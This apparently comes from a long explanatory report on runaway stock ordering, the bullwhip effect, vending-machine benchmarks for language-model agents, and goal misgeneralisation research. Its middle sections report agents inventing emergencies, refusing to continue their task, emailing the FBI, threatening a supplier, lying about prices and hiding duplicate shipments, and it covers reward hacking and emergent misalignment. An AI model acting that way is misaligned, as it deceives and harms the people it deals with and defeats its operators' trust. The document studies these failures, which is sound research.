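Routine stock counts are unlikely to catch runaway ordering in time. The supermarket chain hires an outside company to count each shop's stock up to four times a year, and the gaps between counts in the study ranged from 91 to 244 days. The chain's managers can change automatic orders by hand, which may be a better safeguard if they notice the problem.

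The measures retailers use to track accuracy can also hide the error. Glock, Syntetos and Rekik (2025), in *On the measurement of inventory record inaccuracies*, interviewed 25 retail executives and found that the most common measures simply class each record as right or wrong. In a shop with 15,000 products, an uncounted holiday can would lower the share of accurate records by less than 0.01 percentage points, whether the shop had six extra cans or 200,000. They also found 47 uses of accuracy measures in 37 academic papers, and only nine of those uses showed whether the record was too high or too low.

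### How this differs from the bullwhip effect

Supply-chain managers who see orders outgrow sales may think first of the bullwhip effect, in which orders swing more widely than customer demand and the swings get larger further up the supply chain. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains* describes how Procter & Gamble found it in orders for Pampers. Babies used nappies at a steady rate and shop sales varied only moderately, but distributors' orders varied considerably more, and Procter & Gamble's own orders for materials varied more still.

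The usual measure of this amplification is the variance (spread) of orders divided by the variance of demand. *Deepbullwhip* (2026), a tool for simulating the effect, gives a ratio of 1 for a perfectly balanced chain. *Operations & Supply Chain Management* (2025) reports a ratio of 7.68 for a British dairy product and calls such amplification not uncommon.

Lee and colleagues trace the effect to four causes, each of which breaks one of their conditions for a constant target. Companies update their forecasts when demand changes, order extra when they expect a shortage, combine several small orders into a large one, and stock up when prices are low. The first is the most similar to the holiday cans. After an unusually good week, a shop replaces what it sold and then adds some more because it now expects higher sales. Lee and colleagues model demand as

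$$D_t = a + \rho D_{t-1} + u_t,$$

where $a$ is a constant, $u_t$ is random and $\rho$ is the share of one period's demand that carries over to the next. If $\rho$ lies between 0 and 1, orders always vary more than demand. With $\rho = 0.5$, their formula gives a ratio of 1.75 when goods arrive at once and about 2.6 when delivery takes two periods. The proof assumes that the shop can return unwanted stock free of charge.

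The effect can also build up from one company to the next. In a simplified model in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026), it grows at least exponentially with each step up the chain. However, *A Critical Note on Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (2025) shows that combining orders, one of the proposed causes, can reduce the variance, depending on how demand varies within the combined period.

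The bullwhip effect requires changing demand, but it can happen even when every company's stock records are correct. The runaway orders for holiday cans happen with constant demand of 20,000 a day and a false record at one company. Bullwhip orders also rise and fall, because a company that ordered too much will order less later, while the runaway orders never fall until somebody corrects the record. Longer delivery times worsen the bullwhip effect in Lee and colleagues' model but slow the runaway orders.

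People can make a mistake that is closer to the software's. In Sterman's 1989 experiment with the Beer Distribution Game, four players each manage one stage of a supply chain and see only their neighbour's orders. Sterman found that players tend to disregard what they have already ordered and order more. Lee and colleagues agree that this happens, but argue that sensible reactions to uncertain demand could produce the same swings in orders. Unlike the software, the players can see the beer when it arrives.

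Lee and colleagues recommend sharing data to reduce the bullwhip effect, but this would only partly remedy a false record. A supplier of cans that saw the drinks company's sales might notice that orders exceeded them, but if it saw only the stock record, the orders would look justified. It might even take the orders as a sign of rising demand and increase its own production. Then, once the drinks company corrected its record after the fifth order, the company would have enough cans to order nothing for the next ten days.

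## How language-model shopkeepers turn ordinary events into emergencies

An automatic ordering rule with a false stock record can only order more goods, but a language model that runs a shop can also look in the storeroom, read its email, write to the supplier or wait a day. In tests from early 2025, however, models often responded to a small surprise by coming up with a false explanation and acting on it instead of checking.

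### A simulated vending machine

The best-known of these tests is *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), from Andon Labs, a company that studies how AI agents run businesses. It gives each model $500 in cash and a simulated vending machine that costs $2 a day to run. The model can search the web for products, email wholesalers, and check its cash and storeroom. A second program stands in for a human helper and fills the machine, sets prices and collects the takings on the model's instructions. Another language model writes the suppliers' replies, and a formula calculates each day's sales from prices, product variety, the weather and the day of the week.

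Most actions take between five minutes and five hours of simulated time, and the agent can also skip to the next morning. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent fails to pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score is the agent's net worth, which is its cash, the money still in the machine, and its unsold goods valued at purchase price. Each model had five runs. One person, who knew nothing about the task beforehand, also did one run, playing for five hours.

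| Shopkeeper | Runs | Mean net worth | Worst run | Mean units sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 | $2,218 | $476 | 1,560 |
| o3-mini | 5 | $907 | $369 | 831 |
| Human | 1 | $844 | $844 | 344 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 5 | $373 | $264 | 23 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's strongest models, averaged more than two and a half times the human's result, but in its worst run it sold nothing. The human played only once and got through only 67 simulated days, so we can't tell how much human results vary. When asked, the player said bankruptcy was very unlikely no matter how many times they played.

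Even Sonnet's best run included a mistake like the one with the holiday cans. When the machine ran low, the agent ordered new goods instead of using those in its storeroom, so its stock kept growing. This barely lowered its score, because the scoring counted unsold goods at their full purchase price.

### A delivery that had not arrived yet

Backlund and Petersson read through the logs and found that runs usually failed in the same way:

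1. The agent orders goods by email and receives a confirmation with an expected delivery date.
2. On the morning of that date, it assumes that the goods have arrived, although the delivery may come later in the day.
3. It tells the helper to fill the machine. The goods are not in the storeroom, so the helper reports an error.
4. The agent looks for the cause of the error and settles on a false one, such as a system failure or a dishonest supplier.
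5. It spends its next messages on this imagined problem. Meanwhile the goods arrive, and nobody puts them in the machine.

A person could recover from the third step by waiting for the email announcing the delivery or by checking the storeroom again in the evening, and the agents had both options. Backlund and Petersson found this failure in both stronger and weaker models, but they do not say how many runs it occurred in.

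As with the holiday label, the agent misjudges the state of a business it is still trying to run, and it bases its next decision on the mistake. But here the mistake is stored as text rather than as a stock figure. Before each step, the software gives the model the most recent part of its message history, so if the model has written that the system is broken, its next input includes that claim alongside the facts. This may help explain why the false explanations grew more elaborate, though the experiment did not test it.

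### The $2 fee and the FBI

The most extreme case was the shortest Sonnet run, which lasted about 18 simulated days. The agent tried to stock goods that had not yet arrived. It also wrongly assumed that it would fail after ten days without sales, when the rule was ten days of unpaid fees. It still had almost all its starting money, enough to pay the fee for more than 200 days.

The agent searched for ways to contact a support team that did not exist, and emailed an "Executive Team" about a critical system failure. It then announced that it was closing the business. The simulation has no procedure for closing the business, so the $2 fee continued. Because the agent treated the business as closed, it called the fee an unauthorised charge and then a crime, and wrote an email reporting it to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center.

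When an automatic message told the agent to continue its mission, it refused, saying that the business was dead and that this was now a matter for law enforcement. Its later replies imitated an entry in a federal crime database and then a notice about the fundamental laws of reality, and the last message of the run was blank.

The agent reported that $24 had been stolen and that $476 was still "under attack". Since $476 is the lowest score of any Sonnet run, the episode seems to have cost only twelve days' fees. In a real business, the lost sales and the emails would probably have mattered more than the fees.

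Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, made a similar mistake about a supplier named Adrian Everett. It checked its storeroom before the goods had arrived and concluded that he had taken its money without sending them. The goods did arrive, but Haiku did not check again. It emailed Everett every day, and its deadlines for legal action shrank from 30 days to one second. At one point it demanded $30,926.50, made up of a $272.50 refund, $154 for 77 days of fees and $30,500 for the destruction of its business. Its claim later reached $54,520.50.

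Other runs failed less dramatically. One Sonnet agent had not understood how to stock the machine, but it blamed poor sales on the machine's location and began looking into permits for a new location. In o3-mini's worst run, the agent first mistook goods in transit for delivered ones. Later, it began describing its actions instead of issuing the commands to carry them out, and it continued like this for about 1,300 messages, until the run ended.

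A few agents recovered. Gemini 2.0 Flash declared that its business had failed and did nothing useful for hundreds of messages. It then began narrating its situation as a story, in which it reopened an old email and noticed the date. The email had come after its attempt to restock, so the goods must have arrived since then. It sent the helper to the storeroom again and made some sales.

### Whether the agents ran out of memory

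Language models tend to perform worse as their input gets longer, which might explain why the agents broke down after a while. In the main experiment, each agent could see only the last 30,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of its history, plus anything it looked up in its notes. The visible history grew until it reached this limit, and then the oldest text began to drop out.

Backlund and Petersson concluded that longer input could not be the only explanation for the breakdowns. They reasoned that breakdowns caused by growing input should happen while the history was still growing. But for seven of the nine models, sales stopped on average after the memory had filled, and for Sonnet the gap was 51 days. The correlation between the day a model's memory filled and the day its sales stopped was 0.167, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect positive one.

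This conclusion is reasonable, but the correlation does little to support it. With nine models, the 95 per cent confidence interval around the measured value of 0.167 runs from about −0.56 to 0.75. The result also depends heavily on one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling after 25 days, while its memory took 111 days to fill. Without this model, the correlation rises to 0.81. Its mean and worst scores are identical, which suggests that its figures come from only one run.

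Even a correlation of 0.81 would not show that full memory causes breakdowns. A model that does little each day takes more days both to fill its memory and to break down, so the two dates would be correlated even if neither affected the other.

On average, Haiku stopped selling on day 8, long before its memory filled on day 32, so an agent can clearly break down without a full memory. But three other models stopped selling within a week after their memory filled, and losing older messages may have contributed. Determining whether it did would require the dates for each run rather than averages. The paper's abstract suggests that the breakdowns "do not stem from memory limits", but these data can't show that.

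In a separate experiment, GPT-4o mini ran the shop with 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens of memory, and did worse with more. This makes a simple shortage of memory an unlikely explanation, at least for that model. Removing the $2 fee did not increase its sales, and it tended to get stuck waiting for the next day.

### What newer models do with late deliveries

The strongest current models seem to have mostly stopped breaking down in this way. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* describes a harder version of the test that lasts a simulated year. Suppliers may overcharge, deliver late or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. The agents have better tools for notes and reminders. The score is the final bank balance, so unsold stock no longer counts.

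In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the table with an average of $15,515 over five runs, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. These amounts are not comparable with those from 2025 because the test's length and scoring have changed. According to Andon Labs, the top models tend to use their tools at a steady rate throughout the year and show no decline in performance. In the original test, all the main models used their tools much less after about 120 days.

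The small differences between runs also suggest that early collapses have become rare. Astra's average has a margin of ±$1,074. If one of its five runs had stalled near the starting $500, the margin would have been at least $3,750, even if the other four runs were identical and the margin is a standard error, the narrower of the two usual measures. The same calculation rules out such a collapse for every model in the top ten, but not a breakdown late in the year that lost only part of the profit.

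Weaker models can still lose nearly all their money. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports an average final balance of $35 for Grok 4.3, but a balance alone does not show whether an agent broke down or just made poor purchases.

GPT-5.1, a weaker performer than the current leaders, trusted suppliers without checking them enough, whereas Haiku accused an honest supplier after one failed check. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* quotes Andon Labs as saying that GPT-5.1 paid a supplier before it had an order specification, and that the supplier turned out to have gone out of business. The model also paid $2.40 for cans of soda and $6 for energy drinks.

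Andon Labs reports mostly dishonesty from the newest models. Claude Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged about 21% less than it really had. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that nobody had charged it for. Grok 4.7 recorded in its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments. These agents had the correct figures and used them to mislead others, which is a different problem from misreading a delivery date.

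The report focuses on misconduct, so its lack of FBI-style episodes is weaker evidence than the scores. According to the report, models misremember prices "all the time", so it counts a false price as a lie only if the model had the true figure in view or deliberately made one up. Small factual errors remain common, but they no longer seem to make the whole business fail.

There is still plenty of room for better management. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in the simulated year, roughly four times Astra's result. This estimate is a calculation, unlike the $844 from the first test, which was a human score.

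### Four of five models lose to a stock rule

*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares recent models with a conventional stock-control program. Each agent runs 20 vending machines in factories, universities, hotels and other places for 180 simulated days. It starts with 40,000 yuan, chooses from 1,372 products and keeps its stock in one shared warehouse. Deliveries normally take three days, goods expire, and every visit to a machine costs 35 yuan. The researchers based customer demand on six months of sales records from 99 real machines.

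The conventional program uses the same order-up-to rule as the holiday-can example. It sets its targets from the previous 30 days of sales and weighs the cost of having too little stock against the cost of having too much. In the textbook version, the target should cover demand with probability

$$\frac{C_u}{C_u + C_o},$$

where $C_u$ is the profit lost when a unit is missing and $C_o$ is the cost of a unit left over. If a missing drink loses 3 yuan and a surplus one costs 1 yuan, the target should be high enough to meet demand 75 per cent of the time. The program also adjusts prices by trial and chooses products according to their sales.

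| Shopkeeper | Final net assets (thousand yuan) | Stock wasted | Average shelf space filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309 | 0.60% | 89% |
| Stock-control program | 211 | 0.17% | 65% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148 | 0.27% | 61% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134 | 1.85% | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103 | 0.16% | 32% |
| Kimi K3 | 92 | 0.60% | 42% |

Each model had three runs. All three GPT-6.1 Sol runs beat the fairly simple program and none of the other twelve did, so one or two disastrous runs do not explain the weak averages. All 15 runs made a profit over the six months, ending with more than the starting 40,000 yuan.

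The comparison shows how well the models plan when they have accurate information. It does not show that the program would handle unfamiliar events better. AutoVend does not simulate miscounted stock, and the same kind of rule can fill a warehouse when its stock records are wrong.

One incident closely resembles the old delivery failure. On day 170 of a run, Kimi K3 tried to restock machines at seven sites while an order was still on its way. It had seen that the warehouse held 4,701 units in total, but had not checked whether there was enough of each product it needed. The system rejected all 49 of its requests. Kimi then ended the day and waited for the delivery, which the agents in the first Vending-Bench failed to do.

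AutoVend's design may account for some of the improvement. It gives reasons when it rejects a request, and its daily report lists expected arrivals and delayed orders. It has no email tool, so an agent that drew the wrong conclusion could not threaten a supplier or write to the FBI. Vending-Bench 2 has email and late deliveries, so its results are stronger evidence that agents have become less prone to false emergencies.

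The other errors Shi and colleagues describe are planning failures. In another run, Kimi placed the same order for 21 products six times between days 136 and 169, although some had not sold at all during that period. The warehouse already held 2,158 usable units of one such product when the agent ordered 80 more. The resulting surplus resembles that of the holiday cans, but here the stock record was correct and the agent did not use it.

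This barely lowers the score, because AutoVend values unexpired stock at its purchase price and storage costs only 0.03 yuan per unit per day. The last 80 units added less than 30 yuan in storage costs before the run ended, but a real company would still have to find buyers for them.

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reacted too often. It visited a university machine on day 125 and again on day 126, when it added only four items. Each visit cost 35 yuan, but the machine had earned 5.14 yuan of gross profit between them. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wasted very little stock, but its machines were completely empty on 25 per cent of the days, even though suitable products were in the warehouse.

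More experience did not reliably lead to better results. Shi and colleagues compared days 16 to 45 with days 136 to 165 and found that daily growth in assets was lower in the later period in 13 of the 15 runs. DeepSeek's gross profit rose, but higher storage and visiting costs offset most of the gain. Weather, holidays and accumulated stock also differed between the two periods, so this does not prove that the agents failed to learn. The individual errors are selected examples, and Shi and colleagues caution that they do not show how common each type is.

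*RetailBench* (2026) provides some support from a different setting, a simulated supermarket. It finds that agents often order stock or change prices without using their tools to look up important information. They focus on obvious figures, such as a supplier's price, and give too little attention to product quality, returns and expiry dates. They also often fail to follow up on the delayed effects of earlier decisions.

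GLM-5.3-Flash made a smaller version of that last mistake in AutoVend. On day 163, it tried to send four units of a product to each of four machines when the warehouse had only three units left. When the system rejected the requests, the agent sent all three units to one machine. Five days later, it repeated both the four impossible requests and the correction. The agents in Wang and colleagues' failed runs also tended to correct an action without correcting the belief behind it. GLM-5.3-Flash had a notebook that carried over from day to day, where it could have written a reminder to check the stock first.

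## How training can leave an agent with the wrong goal

The vending-machine agents mostly failed because they had a fact wrong or planned badly. Goal misgeneralisation, as in the example of the dog that dug out the red slippers, can happen without either mistake. Researchers demonstrated it in video games and other small simulations in 2021 and 2022. Companies now use language-model agents for purchasing and customer service, but the evidence for goal misgeneralisation in these agents is newer and much less clear.

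### A definition in terms of reward

Most of the theory concerns reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which an agent tries actions, receives rewards and gradually shifts towards the actions that earned more reward. Developers choose a reward function, $R$, which assigns a number to each step the agent takes. They train the agent in one set of environments and then use it in another that differs in some way.

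*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Langosco, Koch and colleagues, defines goal misgeneralisation as a case where an agent still acts capably in a new environment but earns little reward, because it appears to maximise a different reward, $R'$, instead of the reward it was trained on, $R$. In the dog's case, $R$ is for fetching the owner's slippers and $R'$ is for fetching red ones.

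"Acts capably" is the hardest part to make precise. Langosco and colleagues do it by comparing two explanations of the path $\tau$ that an agent took. Either something with a goal produced the path, or a "device" did, meaning a fixed set of reflexes that aims at nothing:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

The left-hand sum runs over possible goals and the right-hand sum over possible devices. $\eta$ is how plausible each goal or device was before anyone saw the path. A policy (the agent's rule for choosing actions) misgeneralises if it earns a low reward in the new environment and $p_{\text{agt}}$ exceeds $p_{\text{dev}}$ on average.

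The researchers checked this on a small grid. A path straight to the goal's old location had a 99.99 per cent probability of being goal-directed. A path that wandered at random, following a memorised route only if it crossed it, scored 7 per cent. A path to the true goal also scored 99.99 per cent, so the score doesn't distinguish a right goal from a wrong one, and the definition must also require low reward. The researchers generated all these paths by rule, so they tested the formula, not a trained agent. They also concede that the calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments. In practice, people mostly judge by watching what the agent does.

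The definition also never formally states how low a "low reward" has to be, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out. *Goal Misgeneralization*, by Shah, Varma and colleagues, gives a broader definition that covers any learning system. It adds the condition that the agent must be capable of the intended task in the new environment, meaning that developers could quickly tune it to do the task instead of training it from scratch. Without this condition, an agent too weak for the task might count as having the wrong goal. Both definitions are based on behaviour, so they leave open whether "goal" is the right word for what the agent has.

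### When it can happen

Langosco and colleagues name two conditions necessary for an agent to pursue the wrong goal in a new environment. First, training must be varied enough to produce skills that still work there, because an agent that has only memorised a sequence of moves will fail without pursuing any goal. Second, there must be a proxy, a reward $R'$ that correlates with the intended reward $R$ throughout training but diverges from it afterwards.

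For an agent to learn the wrong goal, its training must vary in one respect and stay the same in another. For example, a developer can generate 100,000 different game levels but put the prize in the same corner of every one. Langosco and colleagues consider both conditions easy to meet, since nearly every realistic task needs varied training and contains proxies for the real goal. Whether the agent learns the proxy then depends mostly on which goal is easier to learn. A proxy may be simpler to perceive than the real goal, or it may bring rewards more often and so give the agent more to learn from.

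### The early experiments

These experiments are old by the field's standards, and most used small neural networks that learned a single game from scratch. But they remain the clearest demonstrations, because the researchers controlled the reward and knew exactly what had changed.

In CoinRun, a simple platform game, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else earns points. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, always with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. When they then moved the coin to random places, the agents still got past the obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

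The agents missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent would if the coin were invisible, so it had some effect on their behavior. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that the coin had even less effect. Their agent scored almost the same whether or not it could see the coin, which suggests that it only picked up coins it happened to run into.

"The end of the level" is only a guess at what the agent was pursuing, so Langosco and colleagues tested it by making the final wall passable. In all 114 runs in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. But the critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest value to the spot just in front of the wall. The critic and the part that chose the agent's actions had learned different proxies, and neither was the coin. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*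 still uses this experiment to explain goal misgeneralisation. It describes the agent as navigating to the coin's original location, but the wall test suggests that the agent was just heading right.

Keys and Chests is closer to stock management. The agent moves through a maze, collecting keys and using them to open chests, and is rewarded only for opening chests. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were scarce, and an agent that grabbed every key it saw did well. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent routinely went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys displayed in its own inventory at the edge of the screen. A purchasing agent trained only during shortages might similarly learn to value buying for its own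 sake, but nobody has reported such a case.

Shah and colleagues' most dramatic example uses an agent that others had built for a different purpose. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know. During training it usually had a partner, an "expert" bot that visited them in the right order, and it learned to follow that partner. When the researchers swapped in an "anti-expert" that took a wrong order, the agent followed it too, collecting repeated penalties and scoring far worse than if it had moved at random. It could see its own rewards the whole time, so it had the information it needed to stop. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, a capability failure that did much less damage.

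Shah and colleagues' other main example is Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. They showed it ten sample dialogues in which a user asks a computer to work out an expression such as "j + o − 6", and the computer first asks for the values of the unknowns. Every sample had exactly two unknowns. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns well, but when given "6 + 2", which has none, it asked "What's 6?" before giving the answer. They had instructed Gopher to provide the value once it knew all the variables, but all ten samples also fitted the rule "ask at least one question first". Gopher learned from examples in a prompt, with no change to its weights, so this is not training in the usual sense, but Shah and colleagues' definition allows for it.

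### Why correct feedback is not enough

Nobody gave these agents a wrong reward. The trouble is that a reward can only separate two goals in situations where they lead to different behaviour. If one policy pursues $R$, another pursues $R'$, and both earn the same on everything in training, then

$$V^{R}(\pi_{R};\text{training}) = V^{R}(\pi_{R'};\text{training}),$$

where $V^R$ is the average total of the true reward. Training selects policies by this number, so it has no reason to prefer the right one. More feedback of the same kind leaves the two sides equal. This is the unidentifiability argument.

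Shah and colleagues illustrate this with an assistant that learns from a customer, Alice, how to book flights. Her score for a flight weights its price by −1, its stops by −5 and whether it flies at night by −3, so she dislikes all three. The assistant searches for any weights that predict her choices and happens to find 1, −5 and 2. The last two rows of this table are an invented addition.

| Choice | Flight (price, stops, time) | Alice's score | Assistant's score |
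|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | 7, non-stop, night | **−10** | **9** |
| Training 1 | 4, one stop, night | −12 | 1 |
| Training 1 | 8, one stop, day | −13 | 3 |
| Training 2 | 8, non-stop, night | **−11** | **10** |
| Training 2 | 5, one stop, night | −13 | 2 |
| Training 2 | 7, one stop, day | −12 | 2 |
| New | 4, non-stop, day | **−4** | 4 |
| New | 9, non-stop, night | −12 | **11** |

The assistant predicts both of Alice's training choices perfectly. It has correctly learned that she hates stops, but it has also learned that she likes paying more and flying at night. Those preferences are absurd, but they never caused a wrong prediction in training. On the new pair, the assistant therefore books the expensive night flight. Repeating the same two training choices a million times would not correct its weights, but a single choice between the two non-stop flights in the last rows would have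 ruled them out.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves more generally that if the training situations are ambiguous between the true goal and a substantially different one, training may produce an agent that pursues the other goal in new situations. The proof shows that the reward does not determine which goal the agent will pursue, but it does not predict which one it will be.

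Even training that includes situations that distinguish the true goal from a proxy can fail if those situations are too rare. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, consider training that, like real training, stops once the agent's average reward is within some tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. Let $\alpha$ be the share of training levels in which the two goals require different behavior. With total rewards between 0 and 1, an agent that ignores the true goal in those levels loses at most $\alpha$ on average. If $\alpha \leq \varepsilon$, training can therefore stop while the agent pursues only the proxy. For example, if the goals require different behavior in one level in 100 and training stops within 0.02 of the optimum, the agent can get every one of those levels wrong. It could lose its whole reward in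 a new environment made up entirely of such levels.

One of Shah and colleagues' agents had to collect apples while monsters chased it, and could pick up shields for protection. They trained it on games of 25 steps, which end while monsters are still around, and tested it on games of 200 steps. Once the monsters were gone, it kept collecting shields it no longer needed, at the expense of apples. It could have learned the difference, because training had rewarded it for apples and never for shields themselves, but the difference hadn't mattered enough during training. The agent did not switch to shields entirely, so its behaviour lay between the right goal and the wrong one.

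An agent can also create the new situation itself. In another of Shah and colleagues' simulations, an agent earned a reward for each tree it chopped, and trees grew back more slowly when fewer were left. While the agent was still bad at chopping, chopping faster always helped. Once it became good at it, it cut down nearly all the trees and earned almost no reward for a long time before it learned to chop less.

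### Which goal wins

When more than one goal would earn the same reward in training, the design of the network, the training method and chance determine which one the agent learns, and this is hard to predict. In one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, the agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, following colour rather than shape. The same training could have been meant to teach either goal, so this choice is a failure only if the developer wanted the agent to find lines.

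More recent maze experiments found the reverse, with shape tending to matter more than colour. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects of a particular colour and shape, some with one target and others with two in succession. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 pairs from a set of 24, and recorded which object it reached first. Both teams used image-processing networks and the same training algorithm, so it would be unsafe to assume that such networks generally follow colour over shape.

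Brown and Young gave each object a single score for each agent. These scores predicted which object the agent would reach more often in about 90 per cent of the pairs they had held out, even though nothing in the training had rewarded a choice between two objects. Goals from the first stage of training persisted through the second, even when the second target shared no features with the first. A feature that appeared in both stages gained value and hindered the learning of new ones, so reversing the order of the stages could change what the agent preferred.

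Companies also train their language models in several stages, and this result is a reason to doubt that a last round of tuning erases the effects of earlier training. But the experiment used agents in 8-by-8 mazes, and many of the test pairs had no right answer, so it is about how goals carry over in general and only partly about wrong goals.

### Do language-model agents have this problem?

Applying the definition to a language model requires knowing what its training rewarded, and outsiders usually don't. Shah and colleagues had this problem with InstructGPT, a 2022 model that OpenAI had tuned to be helpful, truthful and harmless. When asked how to steal from a grocery store, it gave detailed advice. Perhaps nearly all its training questions were innocent, so that "give an informative answer" and "give an informative answer unless it does harm" earned the same reward. But OpenAI had also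 told the people who rated its answers to put helpfulness first, so they may have rewarded answers like this one. In that case the objective itself was wrong, which would make this misspecification. Shah and colleagues left open which explanation was correct.

The recent work falls into a few separate lines of research, and most of it fits the definition poorly.

In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) tested whether four models would drift from an instructed goal while managing a simulated investment fund. The instructions set a goal, such as maximising profit, and the agent then received news and emails that pushed it towards a competing one, such as cutting emissions. The drift score is how much this pressure reduced the share of its budget that the agent invested in line with its original goal. If the share falls from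 80 to 60 per cent, the score is 0.2.

When the instructions stated the profit goal only briefly, scores after 30 rounds ranged from 0.51 to 0.93, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o both above 0.9. The agents drifted very little when the instructions added that profit was the "one and only goal" and that they should ignore emissions. How much of the original drift was a fault is debatable, since a fund manager might reasonably consider emails from the fund's stakeholders unless told not to.

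The agents had more trouble in another version of the test, where they had to pursue profit temporarily and then switch to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially from the emissions goal after only 16 rounds of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, though in the hardest conditions it sometimes failed to sell old ones. To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with filler text of the same length, and drift mostly fell. When they instead replaced the agent's own past messages with nonsense, drift rose with the amount of nonsense. This suggests that the agents were copying the pattern of their earlier behaviour and had not just lost track of a distant instruction, but most of the correlations supporting this explanation were not statistically significant.

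Newer models resist pressure to drift from their goal but can still pick up drift from other models. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, ran the same simulation with models from 2025, ten times per condition. All except the older GPT-4o mini showed practically no drift over 30 rounds. The researchers then had each model take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction, while some others seemed to identify the right goal but failed to pursue it fully. In a longer version with a change of goal, most models put new money into the right shares but kept the wrong ones they had inherited. Only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within ten rounds. This could matter to a company that has one agent take over a case from a cheaper one.

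None of this meets the definition of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent learns a proxy in place of a correct training objective. Here the goal came from a prompt, and other text in front of the agent moved it away from that goal. Arike and colleagues list as a limitation that they only studied goals given in prompts. Training may still have had some influence, because they found that messages worked best when they appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, which developers train these models to value.

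A closer example comes from *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), in which a language-model agent navigates a grid to a goal. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent always collected the key and got through. In a version where the key had no function, it still picked the key up in 17 per cent of its runs. The researchers conjecture that training had left it with an association between keys and progress, as in many games. If so, the agent was following a learned proxy where it no longer helped. But the researchers did not examine the training data, and the detour adds a few steps but may not keep the agent from its goal, so the behaviour may not meet the "low reward" part of the definition.

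Training a model on a narrow task can change how it behaves elsewhere. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that a model trained further on 6,000 examples of insecure code could begin praising dictators and recommending crimes in conversations unrelated to code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) gives their figures as 20 per cent misaligned answers on eight selected questions and 6 per cent on 48 questions fixed in advance. The lower figure is the better guide to how common the behaviour was. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), further training on risky financial data had a similar effect, raising the misaligned share of Llama-3.3-70B's answers from zero to about 41 per cent.

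Other researchers dispute how solid this finding is. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the training data. Earlier work had reported that a little good data could quickly reverse the damage, but most of that recovery disappeared once Rao, Gong and colleagues accounted for differences in answer length. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares eight models and 13 datasets and finds that two models with the same misalignment rate can misbehave in entirely different ways. Researchers therefore can't tell much from the rate alone about what a model has learned, let alone whether it has a goal.

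These models do not meet the definition either, because their training examples were bad. The developers deliberately taught them to write insecure code, and the models went on to misbehave in other ways too. Still, the control experiment illustrates unidentifiability well. Betley and colleagues trained another model on the same vulnerable code but presented it as material for a security course, and the broad misbehaviour largely disappeared. Without that context, the examples fitted both "write this kind of code" and "be the sort of assistant that harms people", and the training did not rule out the second.

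**Learning to cheat on tests.** Reward hacking means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, for example by writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. This is misspecification, because the flawed score rewards the cheating. It would be relevant here if a model that learned to cheat at coding then behaved badly elsewhere. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that a version of GPT-4o trained on examples of reward hacking gave no misaligned answers on the main test. The model did show subtler signs, including more activity in an internal feature that the researchers associate with a toxic persona. Results from one model are not enough to conclude that cheating stays confined to the task where a model learned it.

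The evidence lacks a language-model counterpart to CoinRun, in which researchers train an agent on an objective they know to be correct, change one thing, and see the agent competently pursue a different goal. Gopher's needless questions, from 2022, are the closest of these cases.

### What training can do about it

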